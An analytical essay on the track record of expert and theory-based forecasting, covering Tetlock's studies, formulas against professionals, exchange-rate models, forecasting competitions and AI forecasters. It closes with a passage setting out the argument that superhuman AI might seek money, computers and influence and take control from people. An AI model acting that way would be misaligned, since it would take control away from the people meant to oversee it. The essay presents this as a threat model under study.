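Caplan thinks Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy to answer by random guessing. Tetlock left out what he called "dumb questions", which in practice meant questions on which specialists already agreed. He also divided the possible answers into sensible ranges, which ruled out absurd guesses. If people had to write down a growth rate instead of choosing among three ranges, a random guesser might put 60%, but no economist would. In Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock*, Caplan concludes that experts are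 overconfident about questions that divide their field, but that the study provides little evidence about the findings they agree on.

He is right, and his point is a good reason not to use the study to dismiss expert knowledge in general. But it explains much less of the difference between hedgehogs and foxes, because both faced the same kinds of questions.

It is harder to tell whether hedgehogs forecast poorly because of their style of reasoning or because of their extreme opinions. Moderates generally did better than extremists. Extreme hedgehogs did far worse than moderate ones, but among foxes extreme views made little difference and may even have helped slightly. This suggests that combining hedgehog reasoning with extreme views makes forecasts worse. But Tetlock could not assign people to a style at random, so some other trait may explain both how they reason and how well they forecast.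 Bayesian Investor also could not find a definition of "extremist" in the book. The term might mean somebody far from the average forecast or somebody who predicts a lot of change.

The same review points out that very simple formulas beat both foxes and hedgehogs, which is odd if complex thinking is what makes foxes better than hedgehogs. Hedgehogs probably did worse because they often predicted dramatic change and were slow to adjust to new figures, not because their thinking was simple. A formula that extends the recent trend is also simple, but it rarely predicts dramatic change and adjusts automatically to new figures.

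When Tetlock asked experts to imagine in detail the different ways an event could happen, foxes raised their probabilities so much that the figures for competing outcomes added up to well over 100%. The exercise seems to have made the foxes' forecasts worse. Hedgehogs mostly dismissed the scenarios that did not fit their theory, and their scores hardly changed.

### The bold forecasts that came true

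Hedgehogs foresaw some events that most people missed, including the civil war in Yugoslavia, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. They also forecast a global depression, nuclear attacks by developing countries and a Dow Jones index of 36,000 when it was nowhere near that level. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner accept that someone might reasonably tolerate the false alarms for the sake of the hits. If one alarm in ten is correct, heeding them all is worthwhile when a missed disaster does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm. This is a reason to prepare for the events hedgehogs warn about, but not to think them likely.

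Tschoegl and Armstrong suggest another use for hedgehogs. Tschoegl spent six years forecasting the Japanese economy for fund managers, who consulted several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. He suggests asking four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, and averaging their answers. Including the hedgehogs introduces little bias because their errors, though large, went in opposite directions, so their average forecast was close to the foxes'.

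### Do bad forecasts by hedgehogs discredit their theories?

Hedgehogs' theories can contradict each other, so hedgehogs may score badly as a group even if one of the theories is excellent. Suppose half the hedgehogs give an event a 90% chance and the other half 10%, and it happens. The first half score 0.01 and the second half 0.81, so the group's average is 0.41, far worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. The hedgehogs' poor average therefore does not show that every big theory is useless. But if one broad school had been much closer to the truth, its members should have stood out. Tetlock compared left with right, and realists with those who put more faith in international cooperation, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Optimists about human potential did slightly better than pessimists, but the relationship was weak.

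The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita makes a related objection in *Judging Judgment* (2010). He argues that experts know facts but lack a reliable method for turning them into forecasts, so nobody should expect much from their unaided judgment. His own models use game theory, the mathematics of how people act when the outcome depends on one another's choices. Regional experts supply facts about what each leader wants and how much influence he has, and the model calculates what the leaders will agree on. Bueno de Mesquita reports that these models have outperformed expert judgment.

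Gardner and Tetlock reply that the model should have to beat the average forecast of the experts who supplied its facts, not just most of those experts individually, because a group's average forecast often beats 80% of its members. They wanted a neutral referee to run that contest. If the model won, that would show a theory can improve forecasts when somebody applies it consistently, which Tetlock's study of individual judgment could not test.

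The economist John Cochrane defends hedgehogs in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). He argues that Tetlock asked mostly for unconditional forecasts, while economists specialize in conditional ones, such as what a minimum wage will do to employment. He thinks a few firm principles work better for conditional forecasts than a mixture of perspectives does. His example is Friedman's 1968 argument about inflation.

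Gardner and Tetlock reply that experts are no better at predicting changes of policy than at predicting their results. This does not fully answer the objection, because an economist can know what a tax would do without knowing whether Congress will pass it. Their stronger reply is that governments seldom adopt exactly the policy a forecaster had in mind, so he can nearly always say afterwards that his condition was not met. Cochrane's example is also a single success, chosen in hindsight. Friedman reasoned from one big theory in 1983 too, when he wrongly warned that inflation would return.

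### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a forecasting tournament for five teams. Tetlock helped lead one team, the Good Judgment Project, which planned to recruit 2,400 volunteers and test different ways of organizing them. It did so much better than the other university teams that IARPA dropped them after two years.

The best volunteers, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, kept doing well year after year. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the researchers' finding that the best forecasters were more intelligent, knew more about politics and were more open-minded in their thinking. They also spent more time on their forecasts and revised them more often. Training in probability and working in teams helped. Tetlock has since estimated that training improved forecasts by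 around 8 to 12%, and selecting superforecasters by 25 to 40%.

These results made Tetlock more optimistic. He told Knowledge at Wharton in 2017 that organizations could find and develop forecasting talent in ways his earlier work had not discovered. The link between open-mindedness and accuracy fits his earlier finding about foxes. But most of the tournament's questions concerned events less than a year away, so the project could not show whether superforecasters would also do well over the decades that big theories often cover.

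### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock had asked a few experts for much longer forecasts in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 he could score them. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) examined forecasts of two things that change slowly: which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which countries' borders would change. Thirteen people took part in 1988, when the questions covered only nuclear weapons, and 34 in 1997. The table shows average Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts, where lower is better.

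| Forecaster or rule | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Actual base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Specialists and non-specialists both forecast better than a rule that always predicted no change, and better than a rule based on how often change actually occurred. For countries that went nuclear within 25 years, nuclear specialists had put the chance at 72% on average, and non-specialists at 52%. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. On borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists, and both groups expected too little change.

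Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the nuclear specialists may have needed to ask only whether a country had an active weapons program, whether it believed its survival was in danger, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions, aid or military strikes could stop it. This approach combines a simple theory of why countries build the bomb with detailed knowledge of particular countries. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

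The evidence is thin, since those three countries provided all the positive cases, only 15 of the participants counted as nuclear specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and describe their questions as easy ones from a calm period. They also did not measure who was a hedgehog and who was a fox, so the study cannot show whether hedgehogs do badly over 25 years.

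The 1997 group also estimated the risk that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022. Nuclear specialists put it at 11% on average and the others at 18%, so the specialists scored better when no such attack occurred. If one had occurred in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others. Nobody can tell from a single outcome whether 11% was too low.

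## Simple statistical models against experts and theories

The statistical models in Tetlock's study beat even the foxes. Other researchers had found similar results since the 1920s when they compared formulas with professionals who predicted how individuals would behave.

### Professionals against formulas

The sociologist Ernest Burgess studied men who came before the Illinois parole board. He listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offense and whether the man had ever held a job, and gave each man a point for every factor in his favor. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Two prison psychiatrists had also assessed prisoners. Of the men they expected to keep their parole, 85% did so for one psychiatrist and 80% for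 the other, compared with 86% for Burgess's score. Of the men they expected to break it, 30% and 51% did so, compared with 51% for Burgess's score.

Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about 20 comparisons between statistical formulas and professional judgment, and found that the formulas nearly always did at least as well. By 2000 William Grove and colleagues had collected 136 such comparisons, mostly from medicine and psychology. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 of them and the professionals in 8, with little difference in the other 65. Grove thought the eight exceptions might be explained by chance and by the extra information that professionals often had.

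Recent medical evidence is less one-sided. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 124 comparisons of how well doctors and formulas identified which patients would do badly. Formulas did better in 31, doctors did better in 35, and 58 showed no significant difference. The formulas were better calibrated in the four studies that compared calibration. Most of the studies had serious weaknesses, but they still give good reason not to assume that a formula will outperform an experienced doctor.

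Meehl knew that people can notice things a formula leaves out. In his example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict that he stays at home. His answer was to count how often people are right when they overrule the formula. If they mistake ordinary cases for exceptions, they will predict less accurately than if they had followed the formula.

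Recht argues that this way of keeping score almost guarantees that a formula will win. The best Brier score comes from stating how often the event happens in similar cases, which a formula calculates from past counts. But the argument holds only if future cases resemble past ones and the question has a short list of possible answers.

### Adding up a few facts

A formula can predict well without carefully calculated weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares ways of predicting how professors would later rate psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the professors' ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. That figure is rough because it rests on only 23 students. A formula that used test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the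 student's college reached 0.38 when Dawes fitted its weights to half the students and tested it on the rest. When he gave the three measures equal weight, the correlation was 0.48.

To add up facts measured in different units, one first expresses each as a number of standard deviations from the average. Suppose applicants' test scores average 650, with a standard deviation of 50, and their college grades average 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

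| Applicant | Test score | Grades | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 750, or +2.0 | 3.3, or −1.0 | +1.0 |
| B | 680, or +0.6 | 3.7, or +1.0 | +1.6 |

The formula prefers B, although many people would be more impressed by A's test score.

Experts still have to decide which facts to include, and a good theory can help them do that even when they are bad at combining the facts. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded its features, and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

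### Exchange rates and the random walk

Economists in the 1970s had several theories of exchange rates. If the United States creates money faster than Germany, for example, the dollar should fall against the German mark. The theories also used interest rates, national incomes, expected inflation and, in one case, trade balances. They fitted past data reasonably well.

In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested three of these theories on data that had not been used to fit them. They estimated each model on data from March 1973 to November 1976, forecast the dollar's value up to a year ahead, then added another month of data and repeated the process until mid-1981. They compared the forecasts with those of a random walk, which here predicts that the exchange rate will stay where it is. They also gave the models a large advantage by using the actual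 later values of interest rates, incomes and the other inputs, which no forecaster could have known at the time.

The theories' forecasts were still less accurate. The table shows typical errors for forecasts twelve months ahead, in a version of the test that used price levels instead of money supplies and incomes because the demand for money had been unstable.

| Currency against the dollar | No change | Three theories |
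|---|---|---|
| German mark | 13.0% | 15.3–17.5% |
| Japanese yen | 18.3% | 20.6–21.8% |
| British pound | 10.0% | 12.3–14.8% |

Other versions did slightly better than the random walk for a few currencies and periods, but none did so consistently. Hagen had blamed his inputs for the failed forecast of postwar unemployment, but economists could not blame the inputs for this failure because they were correct.

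Engel, Mark and West, in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think*, reply that beating a random walk is too strict a test. As with share prices, today's rate already reflects most of what traders know, so a correct theory might explain why the dollar moved without helping anyone forecast its next move. This is a fair defense of the theories as explanations, but it implies that they are not much use for forecasting. It is also less convincing when the forecasts use data from the period being forecast, as they did in Meese and Rogoff's test.

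Researchers have since tried many other models. Jackson and Magkonis (2024), in *Exchange rate predictability*, collected 8,413 results from forty years of studies and found that the models' errors were on average 4% larger than the random walk's. More elaborate statistical methods tended to make the forecasts worse. The most successful theory was one of the oldest, purchasing power parity, which holds that exchange rates move towards the level at which goods cost the same in both countries.

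Even that theory works best when economists limit how much they estimate from the data. In *Exchange rate forecasting on a napkin*, Rubaszek and Ca' Zorzi beat the random walk by assuming how fast a currency returns to its normal level. In related work summarized in *Forecasting Exchange Rates*, a model that estimated that speed did significantly worse than the random walk.

Theories have recently become much better at explaining movements in the dollar. *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think* (Engel and Wu, 2024) found that a fairly standard model accounts for between 24% and 38% of the monthly variation in the dollar's value against seven currencies since 1999. Before 1999, a similar model accounted for less than 10% in most cases. Engel and Wu attribute the change to central banks, which now reliably raise interest rates when inflation rises. Their model also beats the random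 walk in recent data when given the true values of its inputs, as in Meese and Rogoff's test. But a forecaster would have to predict those inputs, which include a measure of how nervous investors are around the world.

### Models of the whole economy

Models of the whole economy have a similar record. In 1972 Charles Nelson compared a large model that the Federal Reserve had helped build with simple equations that predicted each quantity from its own past. The simple equations were more accurate for most quantities. In 2001 Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian tested Phillips curves on American inflation since 1984 and found that the curves forecast no better than assuming that prices would rise as much over the next year as over the last.

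Many central banks now use models in which households and firms plan ahead and respond to policy. In 2010 Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak found that one of the best-known of these models predicted American growth and inflation about as well as the Federal Reserve's staff and purely statistical methods, but that all three predicted poorly. They pointed out that a central bank that successfully stabilizes the economy removes the movements that forecasters could have predicted. A theory might therefore be good enough to guide policy and still fail to beat a naive forecast.

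### The M-competitions

Since 1982 the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organized competitions to find out which statistical methods forecast best. Contestants receive past figures for many quantities, such as sales or industrial output, and forecast the next ones. The first competition used 1,001 sets of figures and the third, published in 2000, used 3,003. In both, complicated methods did no better on the whole than simple ones such as exponential smoothing, which averages past figures and gives the most weight to recent ones. Averaging the forecasts of several methods usually made them more accurate.

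Complex methods began to win in the fourth competition, in 2018, which had 100,000 series. Slawek Smyl of Uber won by combining exponential smoothing with a neural network trained on many series at once, and his errors were almost 10% smaller than those of a simple benchmark. But all six entries that used only machine learning did worse than the benchmark.

In the fifth competition, in 2020, contestants forecast the daily sales of thousands of products at ten Walmart stores, with information about prices and holidays. The winner used machine learning and beat the best simple benchmark by more than 20%, but only about one in thirteen of the more than 5,500 teams beat that benchmark at all.

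### Predicting children's lives

In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tested how well anyone could predict the lives of individual children, using a study that had followed about 4,200 American families from a child's birth around 2000. Contestants received almost 13,000 variables about each family up to the child's ninth year. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes included the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether it had trouble paying for food or rent.

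Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported the results in 2020. They scored the 160 teams on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the average for every family. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average.

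The benchmark was a simple model with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the same outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. The best of the 160 entries predicted only slightly better than this model, even though sociologists had spent years choosing what to ask these families and many of the teams used modern machine learning. As with the civil-war models, the theories may still be true, because causes that matter on average may be of little help in predicting a single case.

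### Predicting social trends

Social scientists might forecast whole societies better than individuals, because chance events in individual lives average out. In May 2020 Igor Grossmann and colleagues asked 86 teams of scientists to forecast monthly American figures for the following year, including life satisfaction, political polarization, support for each party, and prejudice against Black and Asian Americans. Teams received about three years of past data. Six months later they could revise their forecasts, and new teams joined, bringing the total to 120.

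The researchers compared the teams with three simple rules, which extended the historical average, the latest value or a straight-line trend. They also asked 802 members of the public for forecasts. To put different subjects on one scale, they divided each team's average error by the typical month-to-month change in the past data. In the first round, the scientists' average score was above 1 for most subjects, so they usually missed by more than an ordinary month's change. On average, the scientists were no more accurate than the simple rules or the public's combined forecasts.

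Teams were more accurate if they had published research on the subject, included people from several disciplines, based their forecasts on past data, and used simpler models. Expertise therefore helped, but mostly when the experts also used past data. The pandemic may have made the year unusually hard to forecast, but a good theory of social change should have had an advantage over a straight-line projection during such an upheaval.

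### Why simple models win

Statisticians explain these results by dividing a forecast's average squared error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + chance

Bias is how far a method's forecasts are from the truth on average. Variance is how much they would change if the forecaster had collected different data. Chance is what nobody could have predicted.

Suppose a currency is 20% too expensive, and such gaps close by half every four years. It should then fall by about 3% over the next year, but other events typically move it by 10% in either direction. One forecaster predicts no change. A second assumes that the gap closes by half in three years, and predicts a fall of 4%. A third estimates the speed from ten years of data. His method is right on average, but with so little data his forecast typically differs from the expected 3% fall by five percentage points.

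| Method | Bias² | Variance | Chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9 | 0 | 100 | 109 |
| Assumed speed | 1 | 0 | 100 | 101 |
| Estimated speed | 0 | 25 | 100 | 125 |

The third forecaster does worst, even though he has the correct theory and no bias. Even the "no change" forecaster beats him, despite being certainly wrong about where the currency is heading. The best forecast comes from the person who used the theory for the direction and a rough size, and did not try to get more from the data.

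Variance shrinks with more data. With about three times as much data, the third forecaster's variance would fall below 9 and he would overtake "no change". This helps explain why complex methods began to win when contestants could learn from thousands of similar products. The Fragile Families teams, by contrast, had three times as many variables as families. In another of Dawes's examples, with ten facts about each of 90 students, predictions using the best possible weights correlated at 0.69 with those students' grades. Weights fitted to some students and tested on others reached only 0.57, compared with 0.60 for equal weights. Dawes recommends having at least 15 or 20 cases for every fact before trusting fitted weights over equal ones.

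The table also shows why good methods are often only slightly more accurate than others. Chance accounts for 100 of the 109 points, so even a perfect forecaster would reduce the typical error only from 10.4% to 10%.

### Where simple models should lose

A rule based on past data works only while the future resembles the past. Recht notes that technology companies constantly refit their prediction systems because the systems soon become less accurate, while doctors may use the same risk score for decades. The Lucas critique gives one reason to expect such rules to become less accurate in economics, since people change their behavior when policy changes.

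Simple rules are weakest when something is new and there is no trend to extend, such as when a city wants to know how many people will use a railway it has not built. Before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco area in the 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden surveyed 771 commuters about how they traveled. He assumed that people weigh cost against time, used their existing trips to estimate how much they cared about each, and predicted that 6.3% would commute by BART. The official forecast was 15%, and the actual figure was 6.2%. McFadden admitted that he was lucky to come so close, but his theory let him use evidence about cars and buses to predict how people would respond to a new kind of train.

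A rule such as "no change" also fails when conditions change suddenly, at least briefly. American unemployment was 4.4% in March 2020, before most businesses had closed for the pandemic. Economists knew about the closures and forecast about 16% for April, and the official figure was 14.7%. They forecast nearly 20% for May, but the rate fell to 13.3%, so "no change" was again the better forecast. (The government wrongly counted some laid-off workers as employed, so the true rates were higher, but unemployment did fall in May.) The economists were right that a shutdown would destroy jobs, but they could not tell how long the losses would continue.

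A forecaster also cannot use a naive rule to predict how an outcome would change under different conditions. Someone who extends the trend in petrol sales will give the same forecast whether or not the government doubles the tax. To compare the two policies, a forecaster needs at least a rough theory of how drivers respond to prices, even if the theory is no more accurate than the trend in years when the tax stays the same.

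### AI forecasters and human ones

AI systems can now read the news, choose a reference class and apply a simple rule within minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test in which AI models and people forecast the same events. In October 2025 it reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The best models had already overtaken members of the public. Extending the trend, the institute estimated that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a likely range from December 2025 to January 2028. Much stronger models have come out since, so the best systems are probably close to superforecasters by now and may have passed them. Most of the evidence concerns events a few weeks or months away, so it is of little use for judging whether AI systems can forecast decades ahead better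 than people can.

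## Why some of these forecasts held and others failed

Simple rules often forecast better than theories, but some theories have forecast well. The table lists one forecast that people can check, or could have checked, from each of eight debates.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Condition | Date | Outcome | Deciding premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich, after Malthus | Hundreds of millions starve | None | 1970s | Failed | Poor countries can't raise yields quickly (broke) |
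| Marx and Engels | Workers get poorer and overthrow capitalism | None | None | Failed in industrial countries | Growth keeps wages low (broke) |
| Hagen | Eight million unemployed after the war | Stated tax and price policies | Early 1946 | Failed | Families save what they can't spend on cars (broke) |
| Friedman and Phelps | Inflation keeps accelerating | Unemployment stays below the natural rate | None | Held in the 1970s | People come to expect recent inflation (held then, less so later) |
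| Sharpe and earlier economists | Most fund managers trail the index | None | None, but testable every year | Held | Active investors as a group earn the market return minus costs (held) |
| Samuelson | Soviet output overtakes American | None | 1984–97 | Failed | Soviet efficiency keeps improving (broke) |
| Rowen | China becomes Partly Free, then Free | Growth and schooling continue | 2015 and 2025 | Failed | A rich economy forces rulers to share power (broke) |
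| Mearsheimer | Europe becomes more prone to war | The superpowers withdraw and NATO lapses | Following decades | Untested | American troops stayed |

Choosing other forecasts would change the tally. For example, Lipset's claim that wealth helps democracies survive has held fairly well, while Waltz's forecast that NATO would end has not.

### Five possible explanations

A forecaster who attaches a condition does not have to guess what governments will do. Friedman, for example, did not have to predict that the United States would keep unemployment too low. Rowen's forecast fits this explanation worst, because China met his conditions and stayed a dictatorship. He was wrong to expect that wealth would lead to freedom, and his conditions did not cover that assumption.

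Successful arguments may also need fewer steps. Mill, in *A System of Logic*, warned that uncertainty grows faster and faster as a theorist adds causes, and wanted to limit deduction to social facts that depend mainly on a few causes. If a forecast needs five independent premises, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. But a short argument is safer only if few causes matter. Mill wrote in his *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* that someone who overlooks one cause may reason correctly from all the others "and only be the further wrong." Ehrlich's argument was about as short as Sharpe's, and it failed because he gave too little weight to plant breeding.

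Sharpe's forecast rests on an accounting identity, an equation that must be true by definition. Hagen's forecast failed even though it also used an identity, that total spending must equal output. Besides the identity, Sharpe needed to know only what investors pay in costs, which is fairly easy to find out, whereas Hagen had to guess how much families would spend, just as Friedman had to guess the velocity of money in 1983.

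A forecast might also be safer if people have already seen its mechanism at work. Brazil began linking bonds, taxes and rents to inflation in 1964, so economists could see people learning to expect inflation before Friedman gave his address. Malthus fits this explanation worst, because his mechanism had worked for centuries in his own country and was fading as he wrote. Mill thought a cause might have a tendency in one age and not in another, and that theorists therefore had to redo their analysis for each society. He complained that English economists assumed labourers, capitalists and landlords were separate classes, although the state was the main landlord in India and planters in slave countries owned their labourers.

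Some forecasters predicted the direction of a change but not its date. Gregory Grossman was right in 1962 that planning would work less well as the Soviet economy became more complex. Marx and Engels also gave no date for the impoverishment of workers, but they got the direction wrong. Getting only the direction right deserves limited credit, since guessing by coin toss whether wages will rise or fall is right half the time.

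The two forecasts that held are also both about what people cannot achieve. A government cannot keep unemployment below the natural rate while holding inflation steady, and active investors as a group cannot beat the market. Popper thought social science was most useful when it identified such limits. In a 1948 lecture, he compared them to the physical law that nobody can build a perfectly efficient engine. Twenty years before Friedman's address, he suggested, as a promising but unsettled example, that a country cannot pursue full employment without inflation.

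Claims of impossibility can fail too. Popper also suggested that nobody can equalize incomes and raise productivity at the same time, but American incomes became more equal in the 1940s and stayed that way for decades while productivity grew quickly. The Paddocks were just as sure that nobody could avert a famine in 1975. How far such a claim can be trusted depends on why the outcome is supposed to be impossible. The claim that fund managers cannot beat the market on average rests mostly on arithmetic.

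### Mill's tides and Hayek's ball game

Mill compared the study of human behavior to the study of tides. The sun and moon cause most of the tide, and astronomers can calculate their effect anywhere. Wind and the shape of the sea floor also matter, but nobody can measure them completely, so predictions are usually slightly wrong but still useful. Mill thought a science of human nature could be inexact in the same way but still make roughly correct forecasts about large groups.

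Mill's comparison with the tides fits forecasts about fund managers, because costs reduce every fund's return every year while luck varies from fund to fund. It fits famine forecasts much less well, because better wheat had a large enough effect to reverse the forecast. A forecaster has to measure a cause to know whether its effect is large, like the moon's on the tides, or small, like the wind's. Mill noted that mathematicians could not calculate exactly how three bodies attract one another, while in a society a thousand causes act at once, and he concluded that social science could identify tendencies but not make definite predictions. He still thought that "knowledge insufficient for prediction may be most valuable for guidance", because a government can take precautions against a danger that may never arrive.

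In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) attributed the difficulty to the number of facts a forecaster would need. To predict the winner of a ball game between evenly matched players, one would have to know the state of each player's attention, heart and muscles at every moment. But anyone who knows the rules can soon tell which game it is and what kinds of moves to expect. Hayek called this second kind of forecast a "pattern prediction". He considered such predictions a second best, but insisted that evidence could refute them. The forecast that most fund managers will trail the index is a pattern prediction because it does not identify which managers will do so. Kuran's account of protest thresholds supports another, that revolutions will keep surprising people.

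Hayek's own pattern prediction in the lecture was that high unemployment would return once inflation stopped accelerating, because rising prices had drawn workers into jobs that could not last unless prices kept rising. American unemployment passed 10% in 1982 as inflation fell. But Friedman and Phelps's theory also implied that reducing inflation would raise unemployment, for a different reason, so the outcome does little to show which theory was right.

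Hayek thought that if economists could collect all the relevant facts, they could derive predictions without particular difficulty. Scheall argues in *Lesser degrees of explanation* that Hayek's position also implies a problem with the theoretical models themselves. Hagen's equations and the exchange-rate theories support this, since both made large errors even with correct inputs. Hayek could answer that national totals leave out most of the facts he had in mind, but this is hard to test because he also believed that nobody could collect those facts.

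### Trends that were about to end

Several theorists generalized from a trend shortly before it ended. Malthus wrote before incomes began to grow steadily, and Marx and Engels wrote near the end of a long period in which wages barely grew. Hansen expected slow population growth less than a decade before the baby boom. Ehrlich's forecast of famine came within a few years of the peak in the world's population growth rate.

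Popper thought theorists made this kind of mistake by treating trends as laws. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes his advice to keep trying to imagine conditions under which a trend would disappear. He thought believers in laws of history could not do this, and called their failing "a poverty of imagination." For example, he doubted that Marx's trend towards ever greater accumulation of machinery would continue in a country whose population was falling quickly.

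In a reply reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hudelson argues that Marx did not confuse trends with laws. Like Vidal's defense, this argument works better for Marx's forecast about profits than for his forecast of revolution.

Asking what a trend depends on does not always help. Hansen asked what investment depends on, but then assumed that slow population growth would continue. Mill had written that thinkers with the broadest views are especially likely to overlook what is peculiar to their own time, because they usually look for what is common to all times.

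Hindsight probably explains most of theorists' apparent tendency to predict that a trend will continue just before it ends. A forecast that a trend will continue fails only if the trend ends, so a collection of failed forecasts will contain trends that ended soon afterwards. Suppose every trend has a 2% chance of ending each year, and many theorists, writing at random times, predict that their trends will last another twenty years. About two-thirds will be right, and the trends in the failed forecasts will end after about ten years on average. A historian who studied only the failures might wrongly conclude that theorists tend to write just before a turning point.

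Some forecasters correctly expected a trend to continue. Western economists who noticed in the 1960s that Soviet growth was slowing expected it to stay slow, and it did. The trends that Malthus and Hansen projected also did not turn exactly when they made their forecasts. British wages did not begin to rise quickly until about forty years after Malthus's first edition, and the American birth rate had already stopped falling when Hansen spoke in 1938.

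Forecasts of disaster may fail partly because people tend to make them after bad years, which are usually followed by more ordinary ones. Hansen spoke soon after the slump of 1937, and Ehrlich wrote after two failed monsoons in India. To measure this effect, researchers would have to collect forecasts without first looking at which trends ended.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike comets, people can react to a forecast about themselves and change whether it comes true. The sociologist Robert Merton described self-defeating predictions in 1936 and self-fulfilling ones later. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, quotes a definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to make the belief true. In Merton's example, depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, withdraw their money, and cause it to fail.

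Some of Ehrlich's defenders say that warnings like his prevented the famines. Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* describes this as a self-defeating prediction, saying that warnings of mass starvation helped bring about the farming advances that averted it. Earlier warnings may have done so, but Ehrlich's book appeared two years after India had imported the new wheat seed. He also wrote that no crash program could prevent the famines, which rules out this defense.

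Fear of a postwar depression is a better candidate for explaining Hagen's error. Many members of Congress worried about mass unemployment among veterans, which was one reason they voted for generous veterans' benefits in 1944. In early 1946, households had about $7 billion a year more after tax than Hagen's equation implied, given actual output. By his figures, they would spend 63% of that on services and nondurable goods, and his multiplier of 1.42 would turn this spending into about $6 billion of output. Actual output was $22 billion higher than he had forecast, so even if fear of a depression produced all the extra income, it would explain less than a third of the error.

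Merton's example was Marx's forecast of growing misery. He argued that socialists' warnings about it had encouraged workers to form unions, which then limited the misery. His argument explains little of the rise in British wages, which began when hardly anyone in Britain had read Marx. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck responded more directly to the threat of revolution by introducing sickness insurance and pensions in the 1880s, partly to draw workers away from the socialists. In Russia, by contrast, the forecast of revolution may have helped bring it about, because it gave Lenin's followers confidence that they would win.

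People's reactions are less of a problem for the two forecasts that held. Investors have moved more than half the money in American funds into index funds, but Sharpe's arithmetic still applies to the rest. Friedman's forecast was conditional, so a central bank that follows his advice doesn't meet the condition and can't prove the forecast wrong.

### What eight famous cases cannot show

Only two of the eight forecasts in the table clearly held, but that share is not a reliable estimate of how often theory-driven forecasts come true, because writers remember these cases for being bold, important or badly wrong. Economists also make many routine forecasts from theory, for example that shops will run short of bread if the government sets its price too low, and few people record the successes. Many failed forecasts are also forgotten, so it is hard to say whether the famous cases make theory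 look better or worse than it is.

The cases are not independent. Ehrlich's argument came largely from Malthus, and Hagen and Samuelson were both Keynesians. Because there are only two successes, they could also easily share a feature by chance. If four of the eight forecasts have some irrelevant feature, there is a 21% chance that both successes have it. Someone who checks five such features, unrelated to one another, has about a 70% chance of finding at least one that both successes share.

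A single counterexample, such as Rowen's forecast, is enough to show that attaching a condition does not guarantee that a forecast will hold. To estimate how much a condition or a short argument improves a forecast's chances, researchers would need many forecasts selected by a rule set in advance, such as including every forecast published in certain journals over a decade.

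## Whether this record is a better guide than physics to arguments about advanced AI

Some researchers argue that very capable AI systems would probably end human control of the future. Nobody can check that forecast yet, so people judge how far to trust it by comparing it with earlier forecasts from theory, but they disagree about which ones are similar enough.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the argument in three steps before criticizing it:

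1. Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, meaning that they act to bring about particular outcomes. Such systems are useful, and training may also produce them by accident.
2. Their goals will probably be very bad for people. Developers do not know how to write down human goals, or how to make sure that training produces the goals they chose. Almost any goal also gives a system a reason to seek money, computers and influence, because these help with nearly everything.
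3. Such systems could take control, either suddenly or by slowly gathering power.

Researchers call the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend "alignment", so the second step implies that alignment is hard.

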